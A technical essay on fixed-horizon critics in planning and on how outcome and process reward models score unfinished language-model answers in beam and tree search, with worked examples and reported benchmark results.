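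De Asis and colleagues compared policies for different horizons in 1,000 random 8×8 grid worlds, where 64 steps were enough to identify the optimal policy. Most disagreement with the 64-step policy occurred at the shortest horizons. They suggest learning the first few horizons one by one and skipping horizons after that, but this remains a proposal.

The limit also introduces a cutoff error. If rewards are at most R_max in absolute value, the h-step value of a policy differs from its full value by at most γ^h · R_max/(1−γ). At γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, this bound is 7.2 for h = 20 and 0.2 for h = 90. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) uses a rule for choosing a long enough horizon. In the notation used here, ln(V_max/δ)/(1−γ) steps keep the cutoff error below δ, where V_max is the largest possible value. With V_max = 20 and δ = 0.1, the rule gives 106 steps.

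A short horizon also limits how much training error can build up. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that without discounting, a critic's error at a state is the sum of its one-step errors between that state and a point whose value is known exactly. A one-step error is the gap between an estimate and its one-step target. For a fixed-horizon critic, the known value is V^0, which is reached in at most h steps. If one-step errors are independent and typically 0.1 in size, the sum of h of them is typically 0.1 × √h. That is 0.5 for h = 25, compared with 2 for a critic that covers a 400-step episode.

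### Adding the critic's horizon to the search depth

V*^h(s) is the highest expected discounted reward an agent can collect in h steps from state s. It equals the maximum over actions of the expected value of r + γ·V*^(h−1)(s′). A search performs the same calculation each time it backs up a value.

A depth-D search with V*^h at its leaves gives every first action the same score as a depth-(D + h) search with zero leaf values, so the two searches pick the same action if they break ties in the same way. Each backup adds one step to the horizon, so after D − 1 backups the first search has the values V*^(D+h−1) one step below the root. The deeper search starts from V*^0 and reaches the same values there after D + h − 1 backups. *Finite Horizon Q-learning* (VP and Bhatnagar, 2021) proves the result this relies on, that working backwards from the last stage gives the optimal values and policy for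 a problem with a fixed number of steps.

The result holds only if the model and critic are both exact and use the same discount factor. In the earlier choice between 1 now and 10 on the eighth step, a three-step search with a five-step critic scored action B at 6.98, the same as an eight-step search with zero leaf values. With 30 actions per step, the shorter search has 27,000 plans and the longer one about 6.6 × 10^11. The critic accounts for five more steps without enlarging the search, but the score still leaves out everything after the eighth step.

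If the critic evaluates one fixed policy, the planner optimises only the first D steps and scores the last h steps as if they followed that policy. Suppose that after the leaf, earning action B's reward requires choosing correctly between two actions at each of five steps. Random play does this with probability 1/32, so with a critic trained on random play, B scores 6.98/32 = 0.22 and the planner picks A. An eight-step search would have found the right actions and picked B.

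When a short-horizon critic evaluates a fixed policy, rewards beyond its window can still affect the choice of action. *Composite Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and Boedecker, 2019) trains one part of its critic to count only the next n rewards, but assumes that the agent acts to maximise its full return. It uses this policy because a separate greedy policy for each horizon can behave badly in the long run. A second part of the critic estimates the rewards after those n steps, so the complete critic has no cutoff.

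Suppose a planner used only the first part, with D = 1, h = 2 and no discounting, to choose between moving to X and moving to Y. From X, the agent can collect either 1 on each of the next two steps, or nothing on those steps and 10 on the third. From Y, it can collect 0.5 on each of the next two steps. The far-sighted policy goes for the 10, so the two-step value of X is 0 and that of Y is 1, and the planner moves to Y. Without the 10, X would be worth 2 and the planner would move there. So a reward on the fourth step changes the choice even though D + h is 3, and the planner moves away from that reward because of it. The limit of D + h therefore holds only if later rewards don't influence the policy that the critic evaluates.

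### When the reward lies just outside the window

If action B's reward of 10 arrives on the ninth step instead of the eighth, its discounted value falls only slightly, from 6.98 to 6.63. But a planner with a search depth of 3 and a five-step critic now gives B a score of 0 and chooses the reward of 1 instead, and it would do so however large B's reward was.

A small discount factor limits the horizon gradually. The table compares the eight-step window with a planner that has exact leaf values and γ = 0.875, which gives a scale of 1/(1−γ) = 8 steps. Action A is still worth 1.

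| Reward of action B | Score with an eight-step window, γ = 0.95 | Score with no window, γ = 0.875 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on step 8 | 6.98 (picks B) | 3.93 (picks B) |
| 10 on step 9 | 0 (picks A) | 3.44 (picks B) |
| 10 on step 19 | 0 (picks A) | 0.90 (picks A) |
| 1,000 on step 9 | 0 (picks A) | 344 (picks B) |

With discounting alone, a reward of 1,000 would still outweigh A on step 52. The small discount factor also undervalues rewards within the first eight steps, while the hard window keeps them at nearly full weight.

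De Asis and colleagues compared fixed horizons with discounting in a slippery maze, where a random move replaced the agent's chosen one 75% of the time. Each step gave a reward of −1. The exit was at least 14 steps from the start, and even the best policy needed about 62 steps on average. They tested undiscounted horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 48 steps against ordinary Q-learning with discount factors matched to those four lengths.

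The agent with the eight-step horizon did poorly. It couldn't reach the exit from the start within eight steps, so every action there had the same true value, −8. Q-learning with γ = 0.875 did about as well as Q-learning with larger discount factors, perhaps because discounting still gave the exit some weight. A 16-step horizon did considerably better than a 32- or 48-step one, probably because predictions of distant steps vary so much in a maze this random.

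A window that moves forward with the planner can also cause endless delay. Suppose γ is 1 and a reward of 10 is available at any time, but only once. Taking it on the last step of the window scores the same as taking it now, so a planner that breaks ties in favour of waiting will wait at every step. As in won chess positions, a discount factor slightly below 1 would break the tie.

*LePlanner* (2026) reports a related failure, "horizon-reset procrastination", in controllers that score a plan only by its distance from the goal at the end of a fixed window. Each replan moves the end of the window back, so the controller can keep approaching the goal without arriving. With a five-block window, the predicted distance was smallest at the fifth block even when the goal was only one block away. After the objective was changed to require plans to reach the goal and stay there, the predicted distance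 was smallest when the goal first came within reach.

### Finite-horizon Q-learning and TD(Δ)

Finite-horizon Q-learning also learns one table of action values for each number of remaining steps, but it is for tasks with a fixed end. An agent with eight steps left uses the eight-step table, then the seven-step table, and so on. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls this a shrinking horizon, as opposed to a receding horizon, which stays the same length. The fixed-horizon agents of De Asis and colleagues instead choose every action with the table for the full horizon, H. With a shrinking horizon, an agent that delays the reward of 10 must still take it by the deadline to get the best score.

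VP and Bhatnagar prove that the tables converge to the optimal values with probability one. Their version allows costs and dynamics to change from stage to stage and starts the backward calculation from a terminal cost that can be nonzero. If that terminal cost is a forecast of all later costs, the values also account for costs beyond the fixed number of steps.

TD(Δ), which Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, splits an ordinary value into parts with different discount factors. For example, it can split the value at a discount factor of 0.95 into the value at 0.9 and the difference between the two. A reward of 10 on the fifth step contributes 6.56 to the first part and 1.58 to the second. On the 50th step, it contributes 0.06 and 0.75, so the second part contains most of the distant reward.

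The first part learns like an ordinary critic. The target for the second part, W, is

(0.95 − 0.9) · V(s′) + 0.95 · W(s′)

where V is the first part. Both parts still bootstrap from themselves, so TD(Δ) doesn't remove the cause of divergence that fixed horizons remove. Its purpose is to let the short time scales learn faster than the long ones, and it improved results in Atari games with frequent rewards. With linear critics and matching settings, the sum of the parts learns exactly as a single ordinary critic would. A planner could use just the first part at its leaves, but this would amount to using a smaller discount factor there, without a hard edge.

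### Fixed-horizon critics in recent planners

No planner published since 2025 appears to use a learned fixed-horizon critic at its leaves, at least among research preprints. The closest method is in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026). It computes a separate set of values for each of H levels, working back from boundary values at the last level, and bounds the error that the boundary causes. But it computes these values from a model to approximate an infinite-horizon problem, while a fixed-horizon critic would learn them from experience and look only h steps ahead by design.

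Recent planners use leaf values mainly to extend their horizon. Hamze and colleagues call the terminal cost, rather than the horizon length, "the effective design variable". *MODIP* (2026), which plans with a learned model, adds a value at the end of each plan to account for returns beyond its short search. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) also trains a critic for an infinite horizon, which it approximates with 200 steps when checking the critic's accuracy on a robot arm.

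Some critics have a fixed number of steps in their name or definition but no cutoff. The "h-step" critic in *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates a sequence of h actions, but its target also includes an estimate of all the return after those actions. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) comes closer to a cutoff, with a function that gives the return on the way to a chosen state exactly k steps ahead. The method uses this function to learn a policy from recorded data and joins segments to cover longer stretches.

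Xu and colleagues reduce accumulated error without shortening the critic's horizon. Each training target follows a recorded sequence of actions until the critic rates an action below the best of several sampled alternatives. At that point, the target ends with the critic's own estimate of all later rewards. In their tests on long simulated tasks, this worked better than both one-step and fixed-length targets. Because methods like this can reduce the error without losing distant rewards, the main remaining reason to choose a hard cutoff would be to make an agent short-sighted on purpose, for example as a safety measure.

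## What outcome and process reward models predict about unfinished answers

The developers of a fixed-horizon critic choose its horizon, h, so its limit is known. Language-model search also scores leaves with learned models, but the developers of these models rarely state a horizon. The horizon depends on what the training labels record, so two models that both score a half-finished solution between 0 and 1 may be estimating different things.

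*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms of planning to a language model that works through a problem. The state is the text so far, and an action is the next step of reasoning, often a single line. Adding that step to the text always gives the same next state, so the planner has an exact model and doesn't need to learn one as MuZero does. If a correct final answer earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and there is no discounting, the value of a state is the probability that the final answer will be correct.

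A leaf in this kind of search is an unfinished answer, which developers score with either an outcome reward model (ORM) or a process reward model (PRM). An ORM learns from whether finished answers were right, and a PRM scores each step of an answer.

### Training on the final answer

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained an early outcome reward model in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They trained a version of GPT-3 to write solutions, then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one only by whether its final answer was correct. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict this label.

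Cobbe and colleagues used the verifier to rank finished solutions, but they trained it to make a prediction after every token, a short piece of text that a language model writes in one step. They called it a "token-level value function". It learned more slowly than a verifier that made one prediction at the end, but it eventually ranked solutions better. They suspected that predicting throughout made the verifier more likely to judge the reasoning instead of memorising correct answers.

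Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, proved that this training produces a value function. If ten of the sampled solutions begin with the same two lines and seven of them reach the right answer, the verifier learns to score those two lines 0.7, because squared error is lowest at the average result, as in AlphaZero's training. It learns this even though each label records only whether a complete solution reached the right answer.

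The proof assumes that the model can fit every opening separately. In practice, most openings longer than a line or two probably appear only once in the data, so the model has to estimate their chances of success from similar openings.

Yu and colleagues call a model used this way an outcome-supervised value model (OVM). It is an outcome-trained critic, the same network as an ORM but applied to unfinished answers. Training it on GSM8K requires only the 7,473 correct answers to the training problems, whereas labelling every step of the sampled solutions would take about 2.6 million judgements.

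The score estimates the chance that the final answer will match the answer key, which isn't quite the chance that the reasoning will be sound. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the verifier learns to count these as successes.

Nikulkov (2026) notes in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that the score, like any value function, also depends on the policy that follows, which here is the model that finishes the answer. A good opening to a hard problem might have a value of 0.3 if a small model has to finish it and 0.9 if a large one does. A verifier trained on the small model's solutions learns to score it 0.3. If a search picks better continuations than the small model usually writes, that score will be too low, though the verifier may still rank openings correctly.

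### Reward models trained only on the last token

This argument applies only to models trained to make predictions throughout an answer. Nikulkov explains that the standard reward models used to train chatbots are not trained this way. They learn from pairs of responses in which a person or another model chose one over the other. Training adjusts only the score after the last token, so it doesn't determine what the earlier scores mean.

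He tested seven such models on the first halves of paired responses. They picked the half that belonged to the better response 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On complete responses, the same models were right 84% to 94% of the time. A search that used one of them to score unfinished answers at its leaves would get values little better than guesses.

Nikulkov's remedy adds two penalties to the training loss. If r_k is the score after token k and r_K the score after the last token, the penalties are

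(r_k − r_K)²  and  (r_k − r_(k+1))²

Training holds the later score in each penalty fixed as the target. The left-hand penalty fits every score to the final one, as in training a critic on outcomes, and the right-hand penalty bootstraps with γ = 1. With both penalties, the largest model's accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while its accuracy on complete responses hardly changed. Smaller models generally gained less, and the accuracy of one with 1.7 billion parameters rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%.

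These scores are only approximate expectations. High scores partway through an answer tend to underestimate the final score, so the model gives too little weight to the text it has already read. The target is also the model's own final score, not a verified result, so any error in that score affects the earlier ones.

In one of Nikulkov's examples, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the mistake, then partly recovers as the response gets the remaining numbers right.

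### Labels for whether a step is correct

PRMs need a label for each step, and people have provided many of these labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, hired labellers to mark steps in solutions to competition-style maths problems as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

Their PRM predicts the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Three steps with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60 give a score of 0.56. For an unfinished answer, this product estimates the chance that it contains no mistake so far. It covers only the existing text, and each new step can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The value of an unfinished answer, by contrast, can also rise. In a correct solution that Cobbe and colleagues show, their verifier's predictions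 start out uncertain and become more confident as the solution progresses.

Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first wrong step of each solution. Labelling rules differ on how to treat the steps after it. *AutoPRM* (2024) marks them all as incorrect, while *VersaPRM* (2025) allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake.

Most of these rules also look ahead to some extent. Lightman and colleagues let labellers mark a step neutral if it was valid but a poor suggestion. *AutoPRM* uses a definition by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, under which a step is also an error if the solver can no longer reach the correct solution without revising that step. *VersaPRM* gives redundant steps a lower grade but accepts a logical approach that turns out to lead in the wrong direction.

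Usefulness seems to be harder to judge than correctness. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a process reward model for a system that searches documents to answer questions, and compares its automatic labels with a frontier model's. Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the label depended on whether the step added useful new information. The 0.12 is rough because reasoning steps made up just a tenth of the comparison. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when agents act over many steps, it is often unclear whether an action is correct at all, and developers have to estimate its quality from the eventual outcome.

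### Labels from sampled completions

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaces human labellers with rollouts. It cuts a solution off after each step and has a language model finish it eight times. For its main process reward model, a step "has potential" if at least one of the eight completions reaches the right answer. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) instead trains on the percentage of completions that reach the right answer.

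The percentage directly estimates the value of the unfinished answer when the completer finishes it. The outcome label that Cobbe and colleagues gave each opening estimates the same kind of quantity from one continuation. If the true chance is 50%, a single label has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, and the average of eight has one of 18. So although a PRM is called a process reward model, one trained on such percentages is a critic trained on outcomes, with less noisy targets.

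The yes-or-no version loses some of this information. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, at least one of eight completions succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, so the wrong step gets a good label more often than not. On a hard problem where the completer succeeds only 5% of the time even after a correct step, there is a 66% chance that all eight completions fail and the correct step is labelled as having no potential.

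A correct step can also get a low label because of an earlier mistake. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) applies the method, with ten completions per step, to a model that had to calculate 3x, 2y and their sum for x = 51,290 and y = 90,718. The model gave 153,770 for 3x, which is 100 too low, and then calculated 2y correctly. Completions that start after the second step contain the wrong value of 3x, so most will probably give the wrong sum, and the correct second step would get a low label.

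### A puzzle where the labels disagree

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. Suppose the numbers are 6, 6, 6 and 6, and a solver succeeds half the time from the start. The solver can correct a miscalculation but can't undo a valid step. The table compares three possible first steps, using invented counts of successful completions.

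| First step | Numbers left | Is the step correct? | Successful completions | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 6 = 12 | 12, 6, 6 | yes | 6 of 8 | +25 points |
| 6 ÷ 6 = 1 | 1, 6, 6 | yes | 0 of 8 | −50 points |
| 6 + 6 = 13 | 13, 6, 6 | no | 3 of 8 | −12.5 points |

The division is correct but useless, because no combination of 1, 6 and 6 makes 24. A PRM trained only on correctness should score it as high as the first addition. After the miscalculated sum, the solver corrects 13 to 12 in three completions and adds the remaining numbers. Labels from completions therefore rank this wrong step above the useless division, while correctness labels rank it below.

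To test how much this matters, Yu and colleagues trained three models on the same sampled solutions to Game of 24 puzzles. The first was an OVM. The second was a PRM trained on labels for whether each calculation was valid. The third, PRM-O, was trained on labels for whether each step belonged to one of the puzzle's possible solutions. These labels are close to exact optimal values, since they record whether a perfect player could still win.

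A language model then proposed 20 candidates for each step and kept the highest-scoring one. It solved 76.7% of the puzzles with the OVM, 72.7% with PRM-O and 6.0% with the ordinary PRM. Without guidance, 8.8% of its sampled solutions were correct, so choosing steps for their validity did not help.

The ordinary PRM did much better on GSM8K. With 20 samples and the best search setting for each model, accuracy was 69.0% for the OVM, 69.6% for the PRM and 71.3% for PRM-O. This is probably because correct steps in school maths problems are nearly always useful too. The two kinds of step label agreed 98.6% of the time on GSM8K, but only 56.9% of the time in the Game of 24.

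In GSM8K, the correctness of the steps so far works as a leaf value for much the same reason that material does in chess. A calculation mistake usually carries through to the final answer, just as the disadvantage from losing a rook usually lasts into the endgame. A PRM can therefore predict the outcome fairly well without training labels that refer to the outcome, as long as mistakes are the main cause of failure.

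### Progress scores

A step's value includes everything that happened before it, which is why the correct calculation of 2y got a low label. Progress scores, which Amrith Setlur and colleagues introduced in 2024, measure the change in the chance of success instead:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

If the mistake in 3x had already reduced the chance of success to 10%, and the chance stayed at 10% after the calculation of 2y, the second step's progress is zero.

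The progress scores for an answer's steps add up to its final value minus its starting value, so they contain the same long-range information as the values. For steps that follow the same text, progress and value give the same ranking, because progress subtracts the same number from each step's value. The ranking can change when a search compares different unfinished answers. A step that raises the chance of success from 20% to 50% makes more progress than one that raises it from 80% to 90%, but it leads to a worse leaf. Setlur and colleagues therefore add progress to the value instead of using progress alone.

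Some process reward models score a step by its progress, which is how much the step changes the chance that a separate model, the prover, will finish the problem correctly. If the model solving the problem (the solver) were its own prover, progress would rank steps that follow the same text in the same order as the solver's chance of success after each one, so it would add nothing to the ranking. The prover's success rate also has to depend on the step. A prover that succeeds 99% of the time after any step gives every step a progress of about zero, and so does one that always fails. A prover that succeeds 60% of the time after a helpful step and 20% after a poor one can distinguish the two. The prover can be weaker than the solver and still be useful.

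*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures a similar quantity on the model's own continuations, but uses it for training instead of search. For each problem, the model writes a tree of answers that branch at points where it was uncertain. A step's value is the share of answers branching from it that are correct. Its reward is the sum of two differences, its value minus the problem's average and its value minus the previous step's value. For example, if a step has a value of 0.75, the problem's average is 0.40 and the previous step's value is 0.50, the reward is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. The method then scales this reward down if several answers share the step.

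The model generates new trees throughout training, so the values stay up to date as it improves. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 44.5% on six maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 41.6% when it learned from final answers alone. Both methods generated similar amounts of text, but TreeRL used more computation to learn from it.

### The Qwen team's comparison

In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team compared PRMs trained on labels from people, a language model judge, and sampled completions. Labels from completions generally produced worse PRMs than the other two sources, because a completion can reach the right answer after a wrong step or fail after a correct one. The team's final models used only data on which the completions and the judge agreed.

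Nikulkov reports some of the resulting scores on ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The scores combine accuracy on correct solutions with accuracy on incorrect ones, averaged over four sets of maths problems.

| Model | Source of labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM, 7 billion parameters | completions and judge in agreement | 73.5 |
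| Qwen PRM, 7 billion parameters | people (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Nikulkov's model, 8 billion parameters | final answers only | 44.9 |
| RLHFlow PRM, 8 billion parameters | completions | 28.4 |

Only the two Qwen models are closely comparable, because the other two start from a general-purpose Llama model instead of one specialised in maths. Of the two Llama models, the one trained on final answers did better than the one trained on completions, but their training data also differed.

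ProcessBench tests whether a model can find mistakes, not whether it scores leaves well. In the puzzle with four sixes, a perfect critic for that solver would value the miscalculated sum at 0.375 and the useless division at 0, but ProcessBench would count only the miscalculation as an error. The Qwen team's result is therefore good evidence against using completions to check reasoning, but much weaker evidence against using them to train leaf values.

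### How far ahead each score looks

Suppose a search simulates two steps and stops at a leaf where the answer still needs seven more. The reward for a correct final answer is then nine steps from where the search started.

| Score at the leaf | Steps past the leaf that the labels cover | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the steps so far | 0 | 2 steps |
| Outcome-trained at every token | 7, as the original solver would write them | 9 steps |
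| Share of successful completions | 7, as the completer would write them | 9 steps |
| Progress | 7, as the prover would write them | 9 steps |

The first row assumes labels that record only correctness. If labellers also mark down unhelpful steps, their judgement of what will help extends the horizon by an unknown amount. The other rows assume accurate scores. They would show the same pattern for an answer with 700 steps left, because rewards aren't discounted and the labels always come from the finished answer. So a process reward model can score one step at a time and still have a horizon as long as the whole task, which matters for safety proposals that rely on step-by-step feedback.

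The critic's horizon ends with the final answer, as AlphaZero's ends with the game. If an agent writes a program and the label records whether the program passes its tests that day, the score doesn't estimate whether it will still work a month later. If developers collected the label after a month instead, the critic's horizon would include that month, without any change to the search.

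## Language-model search guided by reward models

Scores for unfinished answers make search possible, but a simpler method is to have the language model write many complete answers and choose the most common one or the one a reward model rates highest. Neither way of choosing needs a leaf value. Guided search is therefore worthwhile only if it gives better results with the same amount of computation, and in recent tests its advantage has usually been small.

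### Beam search and tree search over text

In beam search, the language model writes several candidate first steps and a scorer rates each one. The search keeps the best few, the model writes several continuations of each, and the scorer rates those. This repeats until the answers are complete. A step can be a line of reasoning or a fixed-length block of text.

Suppose the model writes six candidates per round and the search keeps three. The scores in this example are invented.

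| Round | Candidates and scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.50, B 0.45, C 0.40, D 0.30, E 0.20, F 0.10 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A1 0.35, A2 0.25, B1 0.70, B2 0.60, C1 0.55, C2 0.15 | B1, B2, C1 |
| 3 | From B1: "42" 0.90, "40" 0.40. From B2: "36" 0.65, "40" 0.30. From C1: "36" 0.60, "42" 0.20 | "42" 0.90, "36" 0.65, "36" 0.60 |

Picking the answer with the highest score gives 42. A weighted majority vote, which adds up the scores behind each answer, gives 36, with a total of 1.25 against 0.90 for 42. The model wrote 18 steps, enough for six complete answers of three steps each, so the fair comparison is with a vote among six ordinary answers.

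Opening A looked best in the first round, but both its continuations scored badly. Opening D might have been better, but beam search never returns to an opening it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, can return to one. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, describe a version that follows the step with the highest

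average score + c · √(ln N / (1 + m))

where N and m count visits to the prefix and to the step, as in AlphaZero's rule. At a leaf, the model writes several next steps and completes answers from them. A reward model scores those answers, and the search averages the results back up the tree. Suppose N is 10 and c is 0.3. If B averages 0.60 over eight visits and D has an initial score of 0.30 and no visits, B gets 0.752 and D gets 0.755, so the search tries D.

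Tree search can generate a lot of text when it returns to neglected steps. With Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, it solved 88.0% of the competition-style problems in MATH-500, using about 134,000 tokens per problem. Beam search with the same scorer solved 86.7% using about 10,000 tokens per problem.

Some systems explore and compare alternative answers without scoring unfinished ones. Wei and colleagues describe trees in which every node is a complete answer and every branch is an attempt to rewrite it.

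### Guided search against voting

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared beam search with voting on 120 problems from four American school maths competitions. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek wrote the answers, and a scorer of the same size estimated the chance that each unfinished answer would end up correct. Beam search wrote two continuations of each prefix it kept, in blocks of 4,096 tokens, and chose the final answer by a weighted vote. Every method could generate about as much text as 256 complete answers.

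| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One answer | 19.4% |
| Majority vote among 256 answers | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the scorer | 43.2% |
| Guided search, then a weighted vote | 45.7% |

Voting accounts for 20.3 points of the improvement, weighting the votes for 3.5, and search for 2.5. The gain from search is modest given that the standard deviations of the two results are 1.4 and 1.0 points. It also depended on the final vote, since search brought no comparable benefit when Wang and colleagues took the highest-scoring answer instead. Choosing blocks at random, with everything else unchanged, gave lower accuracy, so the block scores did help.

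The same scorer also guided larger DeepSeek models. With 7 billion parameters and a budget of 128 answers, search solved 56.4% of the problems, compared with 50.5% for an unweighted vote. With 14 billion parameters and a budget of 64, search solved 61.0%, compared with 59.6% for the vote. On one of the four competitions, the 2025 AIME, search with the largest model solved 59.6%, while voting solved 67.0%. The scorer was trained on answers that the smallest model completed, so it may have scored text from a stronger model less accurately. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of search from that of weighting the votes.

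*KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks, applies the method to agents that answer questions by searching large document collections. At every turn, the agent writes two candidate steps, such as two search queries. A 4-billion-parameter scorer estimates how likely each is to lead to a correct final answer, and the agent carries out the one with the higher score. The planner looks only one step ahead and doesn't simulate what a query will return, but the score estimates the outcome of the whole attempt, which can run to 200 steps.

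On 230 difficult questions with short factual answers, one version of the agent rose from 59.6% without search to 70.4% with 17 guided attempts and a weighted vote. A differently trained version rose from 58.5% to 69.5% by writing 20 complete attempts and then reading them to produce a final answer. The 0.9-point difference between the final scores is well within chance for 230 questions. The guided version also generated about as many steps as 34 ordinary attempts, because it wrote two candidates for each step, so these results don't show that guidance was the better use of computation. The method without a scorer also worked on tasks that required a written report, where voting is impossible because no two answers match.

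One reason search adds little may be that its candidates are too similar. Huang and colleagues ran a beam search that kept 20 prefixes of school maths solutions and wrote 20 continuations of each. They compared the continuations' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. Most pairs scored above 0.95. Prefixes with more similar continuations tended to produce fewer distinct final answers.

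Huang and colleagues reduce token use by exploring less where the candidate steps are alike. If the next steps from a prefix differ by less than a set threshold, the search keeps only the two with the highest scores and writes two continuations of each instead of four. This cut the tree search above from 134,000 tokens to 14,000, with an accuracy of 89.0%. Token use in beam search fell by less, often between 10% and 40%. The method could fail where two steps differ by a single digit, since they look almost the same but lead to different answers. The main tests compare searches with other searches, so they don't show whether the reduced search beats a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

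### What each kind of leaf score leaves out

The leaf score that takes the least computation is the model's own confidence, usually the average log probability of the tokens it has written. This needs no second model, but it doesn't estimate what comes after the leaf or check whether the text before it is correct. Unlikely tokens lower the average, so a correct but unusual idea can score below a routine mistake. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 get about the same score as three tokens with probabilities of 0.62 each.

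Huang and colleagues ran the same searches with model confidence and with a process reward model. Each cell in the table gives two accuracies in per cent, first with confidence and then with the reward model.

| Model and search | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, beam | 89.2 / 91.3 | 57.0 / 59.3 | 6.7 / 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tree | 90.1 / 92.0 | 61.4 / 63.0 | 7.8 / 8.9 |
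| Qwen3-32B, beam | 98.0 / 97.5 | 86.7 / 86.3 | 33.3 / 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, tree | 98.0 / 98.0 | 88.0 / 84.0 | 26.7 / 16.0 |

The reward model helped the smaller model by about two points and gave the larger one no advantage. The reward model was a version of the small Llama model, so it was probably a poor judge of Qwen's reasoning. Confidence may also have done well because each search ended in a majority vote, which can correct many bad choices made during the search.

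A score for step correctness can catch a mistake that the model wrote confidently. It can't tell whether a valid step is useful, which is why such scores did so much worse than estimates of success in Yu and colleagues' Game of 24 test. In competition maths the difference was smaller. Wang and colleagues put four scorers into their search and into a weighted vote over complete answers:

| What the scorer learned from | Weighted vote | Guided search |
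|---|---|---|
| Final results of completed answers | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Which of two answers is better | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Completions sampled after each step | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Judgements of each step | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Search didn't improve results much with either of the step-by-step scorers. This isn't clear evidence against scoring by step correctness, because only the top two scorers had trained on long reasoning like the text in this test. The gain with the preference model is surprising because the reward models Nikulkov tested were little better than guessing on half-finished answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that their training data, which included answers branching from many points, may explain the gain.

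An estimate of success covers the most future steps, but it describes how a particular model would finish the answer under particular conditions. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if it ran past the length limit, as up to half of the small model's answers did. Their scorer therefore learned to predict both whether the model would finish within the limit and whether it would be right. This probably helps explain why guided answers were 12% shorter on average. If the limit were higher, the same scores would underrate long but sound approaches.

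### How small scoring errors grow

At each selection, an error in the scores can misdirect the search. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a simplified setting, where the goal is to sample good answers in the right proportions rather than always return the single best one. If the scores are exact, a search can do this by choosing each next step with probability proportional to the model's probability for that step times its score.

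In one example, a model writes a, b or c with equal probability, and an answer is valid if it contains no c. An ideal sampler would write a and b equally often. Suppose the scores are exact except that they are 10% too high whenever the last letter is an a. The sampler then writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. These small errors multiply, so after 100 letters, the answer consisting only of a's is about 105 times as likely as it should be.

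Every answer in this example is still valid, and only their proportions are wrong. In a reasoning problem, the same process could consistently favour a style of argument that the scorer overrates.

In another of their examples, the score reflects a step's quality only after the model has written the next step. All continuations of a prefix then get the same score, so choosing among them by score is no better than chance.

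Errors can accumulate over repeated selections, which is a reason to select less often. Wang and colleagues tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 2024 AIME, and 4,096 worked best at every budget they tested. Guided answers averaged about 11,200 tokens, so with 4,096-token blocks the search made only about three selections per answer. Accuracy fell when smaller blocks made selection more frequent, but they did not establish that accumulated errors were the cause.

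Wider search causes a different problem, because it is more likely to find a prefix that the scorer badly overrates. Suppose 1% of the prefixes a model writes contain a mistake but score 0.95, while good prefixes never score above 0.90. A search has a 4% chance of finding at least one of these flawed prefixes if it samples four, and a 63% chance if it samples 100. When it finds one, it picks it over the good prefixes because it scores higher. Planners for simulated robots overestimate leaves for the same reason.

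In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier to pick the best of many complete solutions. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because the larger samples contained more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Taking a vote among the answers of several top-ranked solutions reduced the problem, since high-scoring wrong solutions don't necessarily give the same answer.

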